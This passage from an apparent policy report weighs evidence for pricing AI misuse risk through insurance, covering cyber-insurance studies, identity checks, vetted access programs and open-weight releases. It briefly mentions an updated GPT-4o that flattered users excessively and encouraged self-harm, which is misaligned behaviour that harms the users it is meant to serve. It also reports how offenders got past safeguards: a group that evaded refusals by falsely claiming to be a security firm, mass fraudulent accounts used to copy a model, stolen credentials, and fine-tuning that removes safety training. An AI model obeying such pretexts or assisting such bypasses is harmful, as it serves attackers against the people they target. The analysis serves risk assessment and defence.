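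To study features that are hard to collect for every company, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues matched 105 hosts with others of similar size and type. They found less phishing at hosts that charged more, and more phishing at hosts with popular websites or many WordPress sites. Their reported figure of 77% for the share of remaining variation these features explain deserves little weight, because the model has a separate term for every pair and every country, and missing prices reduced the sample to 82 hosts. The published fit statistics imply that the model has 71 estimated parameters for those 82 hosts, so a close fit is easy to get by chance. The link between price and phishing also disappeared when the researchers left out the country terms.

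Size explains most of the variation in abuse, but security still matters among hosts of the same size. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), Tajalizadehkhoob, Van Goethem and colleagues scanned more than 440,000 domains at 1,259 shared-hosting companies for 15 signs of good or bad security practice, such as outdated software, and combined them into four factors. Size alone explained 71% of the variation in phishing, and adding the security factors raised this only to 76%. But among hosts of the same size, the model predicts over four times as much phishing for the tenth with the worst web application security as for the tenth with the best. Both results can hold because some hosts are thousands of times larger than others, while differences in security are much smaller. A fourfold difference would matter a great deal to an insurer that already charges by size.

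*Herding Vulnerable Cats* also shows that a single indicator can mislead. Hosts with more outdated content management systems (software such as WordPress for running a website) had more phishing. But when the researchers controlled for the number of sites using such software at all, outdated versions were associated with less phishing. Attackers target sites that run this software, and only those sites can have an outdated copy of it, so the first result reflected the number of targets on a host rather than poor maintenance.

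### Cyber insurance claims

Insurance claims come closer to measuring financial losses than phishing counts do, and Woods and Seymour collected the evidence on them in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that linked security measures to incidents at real organizations. The studies defined their measures too differently for a direct comparison, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

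The strongest predictor of claims was the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach. It depends partly on a company's size, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than any other variable. It also depends on things the company controls, such as whether it closes unused network ports. The second strongest predictor was how quickly companies install security updates. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. Another insurer, At-Bay, recorded claims from 0.19% of firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email server, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email.

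An outsider can detect most of these measures by scanning a company's network. Woods and Seymour warn that researchers study what is easy to measure, so a control missing from the list may still work well.

Questionnaires can reach the rest. The broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about their security with a year of claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It published the results in 2023 in Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. For each yes-or-no question it calculated a signal strength:

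*signal strength = probability of a claim among firms answering no ÷ probability among firms answering yes*

A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. The claims include notices of events that cost the insurer nothing. Automatically enforcing secure settings on all systems, a form of hardening, scored 5.58. Tight control over administrator rights scored 2.92, and installing updates for high-severity flaws within a week scored 2.19.

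A high signal strength doesn't necessarily justify a large discount, because the discount also depends on how many firms already have the control. In Marsh's data, 96% of firms had the hardening control. If the claim probability is 1 unit for a firm with the control and 5.58 for a firm without it, the average is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 5.58 = 1.18, so a firm that answers yes gets a relativity of 1 / 1.18, or 0.85. Only 24% updated within a week, and the same calculation gives them a relativity of 0.53, which is a larger discount despite the weaker signal. The hardening control is mainly useful for identifying the 4% of firms that should pay much more.

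### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code from a phone. It protects individual accounts well. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Microsoft accounts in which MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. In a study of Google accounts, device-based MFA stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

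In Marsh's data, however, MFA had the weakest link to claims among the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour compared. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25. Requiring it for administrator accounts scored 0.85, and for critical data 0.84, so firms with these rules had slightly more claims than firms without them. Only firms that said they required MFA in all three cases did clearly better, with a score of 1.44.

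One likely reason is that companies use MFA on only some of their systems. Scott Stransky of Marsh McLennan told Cybersecurity Dive that many do this so they can truthfully say they have it. An attacker can then log in through a system that lacks it. Woods and Seymour add that Marsh's clients may be large organizations whose attackers have the resources to get around MFA, for example by taking over an employee's phone number.

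The variety of ways claims begin may also explain much of the gap. MFA protects logins, but a claim can also begin with an unpatched server or a fraudulent invoice. If 31% of claims begin with a stolen password and MFA prevents 99% of those, total claims fall by about 31%, and the signal strength is 1 / 0.69, or roughly 1.44. Similarly, a filter that blocked nearly all requests for malware would reduce an AI provider's total losses only modestly if most of them came from fraud.

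Marsh updated its research in 2025. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly all firms now have MFA, so having it distinguishes firms less well than it used to. The quality of the MFA still distinguishes them. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds. Each additional 25% of computers covered by software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach.

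The update also found that firms that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, even though such rehearsals mostly cover what to do after a break-in. Marsh suggests that rehearsals also lead firms to improve their other defenses. It is just as possible that the firms that hold rehearsals are more careful and were already less likely to suffer a breach. Woods and Seymour found a similar pattern in ransomware cases, where 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so it was probably a sign of a well-run company.

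### Why better-protected firms can have more losses

Although careful management makes controls look more effective than they are, differences in threat can have the opposite effect. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's 2021 review of research on cyber risk, explains losses by three underlying causes: the threat a firm faces, its exposure and its security. Firms that face more threat tend to buy more security. A study that compares losses with security alone can therefore find more break-ins at firms that spend more on security or install updates more diligently. Banks, for example, invest heavily in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because criminals expect to find money there.

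An invented case shows how far this can go. Take 100 banks and 100 bakeries, and a control that halves the chance of a loss at either:

| | Chance of loss without control | Chance of loss with control | Firms with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 20% | 10% | 90 of 100 |
| Bakeries | 2% | 1% | 10 of 100 |

The 100 firms with the control are 90 banks and 10 bakeries, and they can expect 9.1 losses in total. The 100 firms without it are 10 banks and 90 bakeries, and they can expect 3.8. The control halves each firm's risk, yet the firms that have it suffer losses more than twice as often. Like the banks, an AI provider with the most capable model may attract the most determined criminals and build the strongest safeguards because of them.

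Timing can mislead in the same way, since firms often buy security after an attack. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms that had answered a compulsory government survey. Firms with more precautions reported more incidents, even after the researchers allowed for size and industry. Some of the difference may also arise because firms with more precautions detect more attempted attacks, which the survey counted.

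To get round the timing problem, the study used an instrumental variable, something that changes a firm's precautions but should have no other connection with its incidents. The variable was whether a firm said it had fully followed security guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017. The 384 firms that said so had an average of 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had an incident, against 49%. Dividing the gap of 7 percentage points by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a crude estimate of about 6 points fewer per precaution. The full analysis, which also adjusts for firms' characteristics, estimates that six basic precautions would cut the yearly chance of an incident at the riskiest firms from 80% to 42%.

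The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Firms that follow a government document of more than 140 pages are probably more careful in ways the survey did not cover, such as how well they train their staff. The method attributes the effect of all that care to 1.1 additional precautions. Gandal and colleagues also draw no conclusions about particular precautions, so an insurer couldn't use their figures to set a discount for MFA alone.

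### Setting a price and rewarding a change

An insurer can set a price without knowing why a feature predicts losses. If registrars that offer free security certificates have 81% fewer phishing domains, and the pattern lasts, a lower price for them is accurate even if the certificates do nothing to reduce phishing. The certificates may be common at a type of registrar that phishers avoid for other reasons.

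An insurer could lose money by offering the discount to any registrar that starts giving away certificates. Suppose a registrar has expected losses of $100,000 and adopts free certificates to get 81% off. The insurer now collects $19,000 to cover losses that are still $100,000. The losses might even grow, since a certificate makes a phishing site look more trustworthy. The correlation held among registrars that chose free certificates for other reasons, but it doesn't apply to those that adopt them because of the premium.

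The banks and bakeries show the opposite danger. An insurer that knew only whether a firm had the control would charge firms with it for a 9.1% chance of loss and firms without it for a 3.8% chance. Premiums would cover losses as long as no firm changed anything. But a bank could more than halve its premium by removing the control, even though doing so would double its real risk to 20%. A regulator who wants premiums to make providers safer therefore needs an estimate of how adopting a feature changes a provider's risk. The best source is an experiment or a rule change that affects only some providers.

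Woods and Seymour think that people can take this worry too far. Hardly any security measure has been tested in a randomized trial of whole firms, and they would act on a correlation when technical knowledge supports it. That standard makes sense for fast updating, which closes holes that attackers are known to use, and it would rule out a discount for free certificates. But knowing how a measure works only establishes the direction of its effect. The insurer still has to decide whether the discount should be 5% or 50%, and it may have only the confounded figures to go on.

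### How AI providers differ

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk and colleagues) got 1,066 observations from a few dozen registrars by treating each top-level domain separately. An insurer could partly make up for the small number of AI providers in the same way, by treating each provider's products separately. For instance, a provider might check the identity of API customers but not of people who use its chat app. The two groups would still use the model for different things, so the insurer would have to account for that when comparing their losses.

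Registrars all sell nearly the same thing. A phishing page works about as well at one address as at another, so price and convenience can decide which registrar a criminal uses. AI models differ in what they can do, and someone who needs the most capable one may accept a higher price or an identity check, so the coefficients for discounts and restrictions could be much smaller for AI.

They could also go out of date sooner. Even in cyber insurance, Marsh noted in its 2023 report that newer products had overtaken the endpoint security tools it had ranked third. Woods and Seymour discarded studies from before 2017 because the threats had changed. They add that none of the controls they reviewed would stop a deepfake of a company's chief executive, since a deepfake doesn't require breaking into the company's network.

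These industries differ from AI most in the losses involved. All of these studies count events, and most give a trivial event the same weight as a disaster. Only about a tenth of the Israeli firms that had handled an incident said it had harmed them. Counting may be good enough for AI-assisted phishing, where losses are frequent and mostly small. For attacks with biological weapons, the count so far is presumably zero for every provider, so a regression can't estimate the effect of any feature.

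## Customer identity checks and limits on access

Registrars that restricted who could register had less phishing, but some of the phishers probably just bought their domains elsewhere. AI providers face the same problem when they decide who can use their models. The most direct restriction is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies who a customer is and sometimes what the customer intends. Banks developed the practice, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending it to companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. They argued that a company can cut off a customer who reaches its computers over the internet, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. This argument also applies to customers who use finished models.

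### From sign-up to return

A customer meets the controls in roughly this order:

| Control | What the provider does | What an outsider can verify | Term of the loss chain it should lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Asks for an email address or phone number; blocks some countries | Nearly everything, by opening test accounts | Attempts |
| Payment | Charges for access | Prices and accepted payment methods | Attempts |
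| Identity or organization check | Compares an ID with a selfie, or looks up a company's registration | When the check appears, but not how many false documents pass | Attempts |
| Usage limits | Caps messages, spending or the number of users | Published limits | Attempts |
| Vetted access | Opens dangerous capabilities only to approved customers | Published criteria, but not how strictly staff apply them | Attempts with those capabilities |
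| Monitoring | Searches conversations for misuse | Little without an audit | Share that get past controls |
| Suspension | Closes the account | Total bans, but seldom their speed | Cost of the harm |
| Prevention of return | Recognizes banned people who open new accounts | Almost nothing without an audit | Attempts |

How much an identity check achieves depends on what happens after a ban. Suppose a criminal earns $40 a day with the help of an account, and the provider bans him after five days on average. Each account brings him $200, so he will keep opening new ones as long as a replacement costs less than that. If an identity check raises the cost of a replacement from $5 to $150, he still makes $50 per account and stays. But if the provider also shortens the time to a ban from five days to three, an account brings in only $120 and he has no reason to return. The figures are hypothetical,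 but the condition for giving up is general:

*daily gain × days until the ban < cost of a new account*

The same check could therefore justify a large discount at a provider that bans quickly and almost none at a provider that bans slowly.

### Who has to show identification

OpenAI began verifying organizations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), developers who wanted OpenAI's most advanced models had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Anthropic asks for identification in a few situations, such as when a customer wants certain capabilities or when a routine integrity check prompts it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address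 and registration number.

Both companies use the contractor Persona to process IDs. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, notes this in OpenAI's case. This creates some accumulation risk, because a forgery that fools Persona could work at both providers.

OpenAI and Anthropic would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about identity checks, so the answer would reveal little about either. An insurer would learn more by asking what share of a provider's messages and API calls comes from verified customers, and what that share is among the requests that the provider's own monitoring flags as risky.

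### Vetted access for security and biology

It is hard to tell security work from crime by reading a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who will fix them or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic now block much of this work by default but allow it for people they have vetted. In April 2026 OpenAI announced it was extending its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) favors objective criteria such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, applied automatically where possible, over case-by-case decisions about who deserves access.

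OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the code but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, also prepared the live attack. OpenAI intended this version to be more permissive, but not much more capable. Vetting should therefore reduce the number of misuse attempts, but a larger share of those attempts will get past the looser controls.

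Vetting has to reduce the share of malicious users a lot to make up for looser controls. A later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of advanced security requests in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The imaginary provider in the first section had one malicious user in 1,000, and 25% of attempts got past its controls. If 95% of attempts by vetted users get past them, vetting must cut the malicious share by 74%, to one in 3,800, just to keep successful attempts per user the same. The cut must be larger if the more permissive model also makes extra harm possible. An insurer who only compared losses among vetted and ordinary users might conclude that vetting causes losses, as in the example of the banks and the bakeries.

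Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
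| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also proof of security credentials or past work | In-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An insurer should give more credit for conditions that are enforced than for those that rest on the applicant's word. Organizations in the upper two tiers attest that they run background checks and use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA), but the weak link between MFA and claims in Marsh's data is a reason to be wary of such statements. By contrast, Anthropic's software deactivates access for a workspace whose API keys break the rules, and an organization on the API that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it complies.

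Monitoring also varies within each program. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organizations. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is using its models, and why, when customers reach them through another company's platform. These differences could let an insurer compare customers of the same provider. An insurer could also compare tiers after December 15, 2026, when Anthropic will start requiring phishing-resistant MFA for Defense Access and stop accepting API keys there. Members of the higher Red Team tier already face both rules, so if account thefts fall in Defense Access but not in Red Team, the rule change is probably the reason.

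Vetted access for biology is newer. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model and planned to lift that restriction for a small number of researchers. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that organizations could apply to by November. Approval for security work does not remove the biology safeguards.

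### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organizations had access at first, and the company added about 150 more in June. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

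Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. An insurer who had rated Anthropic on that policy would not have foreseen the company's most important access decision of the year. The insurer could just as easily miss a decision to relax a restriction that the policy doesn't require.

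The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. In June Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that diverted security requests to a weaker model. It offered its partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the security filters. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary let Mythos 5 return first, for trusted defenders, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction. The same week, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Access limits from that summer partly reflect what the government wanted, so they are weaker evidence of how careful each provider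 is.

### Would a stricter check have stopped known offenders?

The clearest case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to work for a security company testing defenses. Anthropic investigated for about ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

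A passport check would probably not have stopped this group, because an intelligence service can supply documents and people to match them, but requiring proof that the security company was real might have. Under Anthropic's current rules, a testing firm needs a recognized accreditation or similar credential. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A patient state could set up such a firm or break into a real one, but either would take far more effort than making a false claim in a prompt.

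An identity check is more likely to deter a lone criminal than a spy. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a lone criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Having to provide a record of his face might have deterred him. The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Some of them might have passed Persona's identity check too, since they had already deceived employers.

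Identity checks at sign-up don't stop offenders who use a genuine customer's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused the group of collecting exposed customer credentials, using them to enter Microsoft's AI services and reselling the access. Buyers used the access to make illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. Short-lived keys would have helped more than identity checks. If a key lasts seven days and leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for three and a half days on average.

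Identity checks look most useful against offenders who need many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so a cap on use per account might have stopped little of the copying. A check that accepted each ID only once would have forced the companies to find about 24,000 IDs. Copying a model mainly hurts its developer, but spammers and fraud rings also need many accounts.

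Requiring payment is a milder check, which xAI tried under pressure. In January 2026, people were using its Grok model to sexualize photographs of real women and minors, at a rate of 6,700 images an hour by one estimate. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and also said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. The two changes came too close together to tell how much the payment requirement contributed to any later decline in such images.

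In nearly all these cases, a provider caught someone who had already gained access. Nobody keeps a record of people who gave up when the provider asked for an ID, so the cases can show how a check might fail but not how many offenders it deters.

### Experience in banking, SIM cards and DNA synthesis

Other industries have had identity checks for longer, and their experience shows that firms don't always carry out the checks required of them. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Under international standards, such firms should identify their clients. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. An insurer could run the same kind of test on AI providers for the price of a few hundred accounts.

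DNA synthesis companies screen both customers and the sequences they order. In a test that MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of a dangerous virus. The researchers mainly tested sequence screening, so their result is weaker evidence about customer checks. Since no known attack has used synthetic DNA, nobody can measure whether either kind of screening has lowered losses.

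Harm from the misuse of SIM cards is common enough to measure, but the results of registering buyers are discouraging. Many governments require buyers of prepaid cards to register, largely to fight crime. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in 2016 that no empirical evidence showed that registration directly reduces crime. It cited Mexico, which introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent or investigate crimes. GSMA has an interest in this conclusion because operators bear the cost of registration. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that registration had no effect, but it leaves an insurer with no basis for a discount.

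Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that banking rules against money laundering deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered. He counted money that the authorities seized, so his estimate leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams came closer to measuring deterrence. They found that after a 2008 Colombian rule made banks watch for drug money, deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. This is fairly good evidence that checks can keep criminals out of the institutions that run them. But traffickers who stop using banks can keep their money elsewhere, and the study does not show that they sold fewer drugs.

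### Where refused customers go

AI providers' checks could produce the same split between the institution's losses and society's. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraud attempts a year with provider A's model, and 25% get past its controls. A then introduces identity checks, and attempts with its model fall by half. Of the 500 attempts A no longer receives, 400 move to provider B and 100 never happen.

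| Successful attempts | Before | After, at A | After, at B | After, total | Change for A | Change for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's controls equal A's (25% get past) | 250 | 125 | 100 | 225 | −50% | −10% |
| B's controls are weaker (40% get past) | 250 | 125 | 160 | 285 | −50% | +14% |

A's insurer could justify a relativity of 0.5 in both rows. B's insurer should raise B's premium even though B has changed nothing. An insurer that covers both providers shares society's interest in reducing total harm, and in the second row it would lose money by paying A to introduce the checks. If B's model is less useful to criminals, so that a success at B does half as much harm as one at A, the second row's 160 successes count as 80, and total harm falls by 18%.

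Criminologists have found that displacement is usually incomplete. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks and street lighting, and found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, nearby crime that the measure did not target also fell. Displacement is probably more common between AI providers, because a fraudster can open an account with another chatbot in minutes, while a burglar has to learn a new neighborhood.

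It should be smallest when no rival offers anything comparable. Anthropic was in that position with Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI has since restricted its own strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers. If all the leading providers restrict such models, the customers they refuse can use only weaker models or ones they can download.

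Measuring displacement would require data on new accounts and abuse at rival providers in the weeks after one provider tightens its checks. A regulator could require providers to share these figures, and so could an insurer that covers several of them. An insurer that covers only one provider would see the drop in claims but could not tell where the offenders went.

### What checks cost honest customers

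Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate check turns away mostly honest users. The imaginary provider has two million users, of whom 2,000 are malicious. A check that stops half of the malicious users and wrongly rejects 2% of the others would turn away 1,000 malicious users and about 40,000 honest ones. At $1 per user, checking everyone would cost $2 million, twice the total harm from misuse in the example.

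Checking only the riskiest customers works much better. Suppose the provider can pick out 5% of its users who account for 80% of the offenders. Checking these 100,000 users costs $100,000, stops 800 offenders and turns away about 2,000 honest users. If the offenders it misses are no more skilled than those it stops, the check prevents $400,000 of harm. But the provider bears only 5% of the harm, so it would spend $100,000 to save $20,000. Neither the provider nor an insurer concerned only with claims would want the check, although society would gain from it.

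Identity checks can reject legitimate customers. In *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer paying $200 complained that verification had failed with a passport, a driver's license and a national ID. Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs, which shuts out some people who have no other kind. Refusing access to a security team can also leave a flaw unrepaired. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At the time, it was giving Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations.

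Identity checks also create records that thieves want. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic neither copies the images to its own systems nor trains models on them. Some users still worry about other uses of their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Images held by a contractor can also still be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside company had exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. An insurer that gives a provider a discount for checking IDs may have to pay for a similar breach under the same provider's cyber policy.

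## Open weights, hosted access and other ways of releasing a model

A provider can check customers' identities only if they have to use its servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without an account. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes release as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to weights, data and code that anyone can download. The forms differ in what the provider can still do after harm begins:

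| Form of release | See | Limit | Repair | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use | Which staff have access | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted product, such as a chat app | Conversations and accounts | Users, features, amount of use | For everyone at once | Yes |
| Hosted API | Requests, but often not the person behind them | Keys, spending, topics | For everyone at once | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers' training data and later requests | What customers may train on | Possibly one altered version at a time | Yes |
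| Downloadable weights | Download counts | License terms, which are hard to enforce | Only for people who install a new version | No |

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer trains the model further on its own examples, but the altered model stays on the provider's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used such services to undo a model's safety training. The provider can still inspect the training data and shut down the altered model.

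Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show how open weights limit a developer's ability to fix a model after release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

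The use of downloadable models can still sometimes be monitored. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people run open models on their own computers, on rented cloud computers or through companies that specialize in hosting models, such as Together. The specialized hosts know which models their customers use, so they could monitor that use. An insurer could rate these hosts much as it would rate any other provider of hosted access.

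### Removable safeguards and added harm

The main argument that open weights raise losses is that users can remove the safeguards. They can switch off separate filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models altered for this purpose. In the loss chain, the share of attempts that get past controls could approach 100%. The imaginary provider in the first section had 2,000 attempts at fraud a year, of which 25% got past its controls and led to 20 frauds. If all 2,000 got through, they would lead to 80 frauds, costing $4 million instead of $1 million.

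Kapoor and colleagues reply that only the marginal risk should count, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what people could do with closed models or older tools. In the example, if the same people would otherwise have used the hosted model, 20 of the 80 frauds would have happened anyway, so the open release added 60 frauds, or $3 million. If the hosted model's controls had let 90% of attempts through, the open release would have added only 8 frauds.

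Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, estimates the existing risk, lists the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the method themselves to two kinds of misuse:

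- They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use the new models too.
- They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent. Fine-tuning lets people with little skill produce images of a particular person, and many image models run on a laptop.

The judgment about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. By 2026 open models could carry out parts of a simulated attack on a company network. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on the open model Kimi K3 didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These tests don't show that losses have risen, but an insurer can no longer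 assume that open models are too weak to help attackers.

The method remains useful, though few people apply it fully. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises total harm by 5% over the level before it, no single release looks important, but harm ends up 63% higher.

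Marginal risk can also understate total harm when several developers release similar models. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Each of the three developers could therefore argue that its model added almost no risk because the other two existed. If the three models together added $9 million of harm, premiums based on each model's marginal harm would total close to zero. To cover the full amount, an insurer or regulator would have to divide it among the developers, perhaps by usage.

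Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and in one of them the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But another group's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss didn't work, and it is unclear whether filtering can prevent hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as defense. Someone with enough data can also teach the model what it missed. Still, data filtering could help an insurer tell one open model from another, which the form of release alone can't do.

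### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model that is far behind the best closed models adds less to what criminals can do, and defenders have had time to prepare. The usual measure of the lag is the time between the open model's release and that of the first closed model to reach its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this measure for general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) use it for hacking.

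| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 175 days when its weights came out |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |

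AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Its tests of GLM-5.2 don't show whether open models will soon match the much larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but $1,000 would pay for about 840 attempts with it, compared with fewer than 12 with Opus 4.6. An insurer who looked only at capability would miss how price affects the number of attempts an attacker can afford.

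### Which models offenders use

The largest study of underground services found that most criminals did not use open weights, though one might expect them to if open weights were clearly better for crime. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services that used language models to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. They obtained nine of the services, two free and seven by buying them, and identified the model behind seven.

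Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's hosted models, and one, FreedomGPT, ran on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The researchers inferred the model behind three services partly from its writing, using a classifier with 87% precision. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people share chatbots. Of these, 196 used closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and two used an open one.

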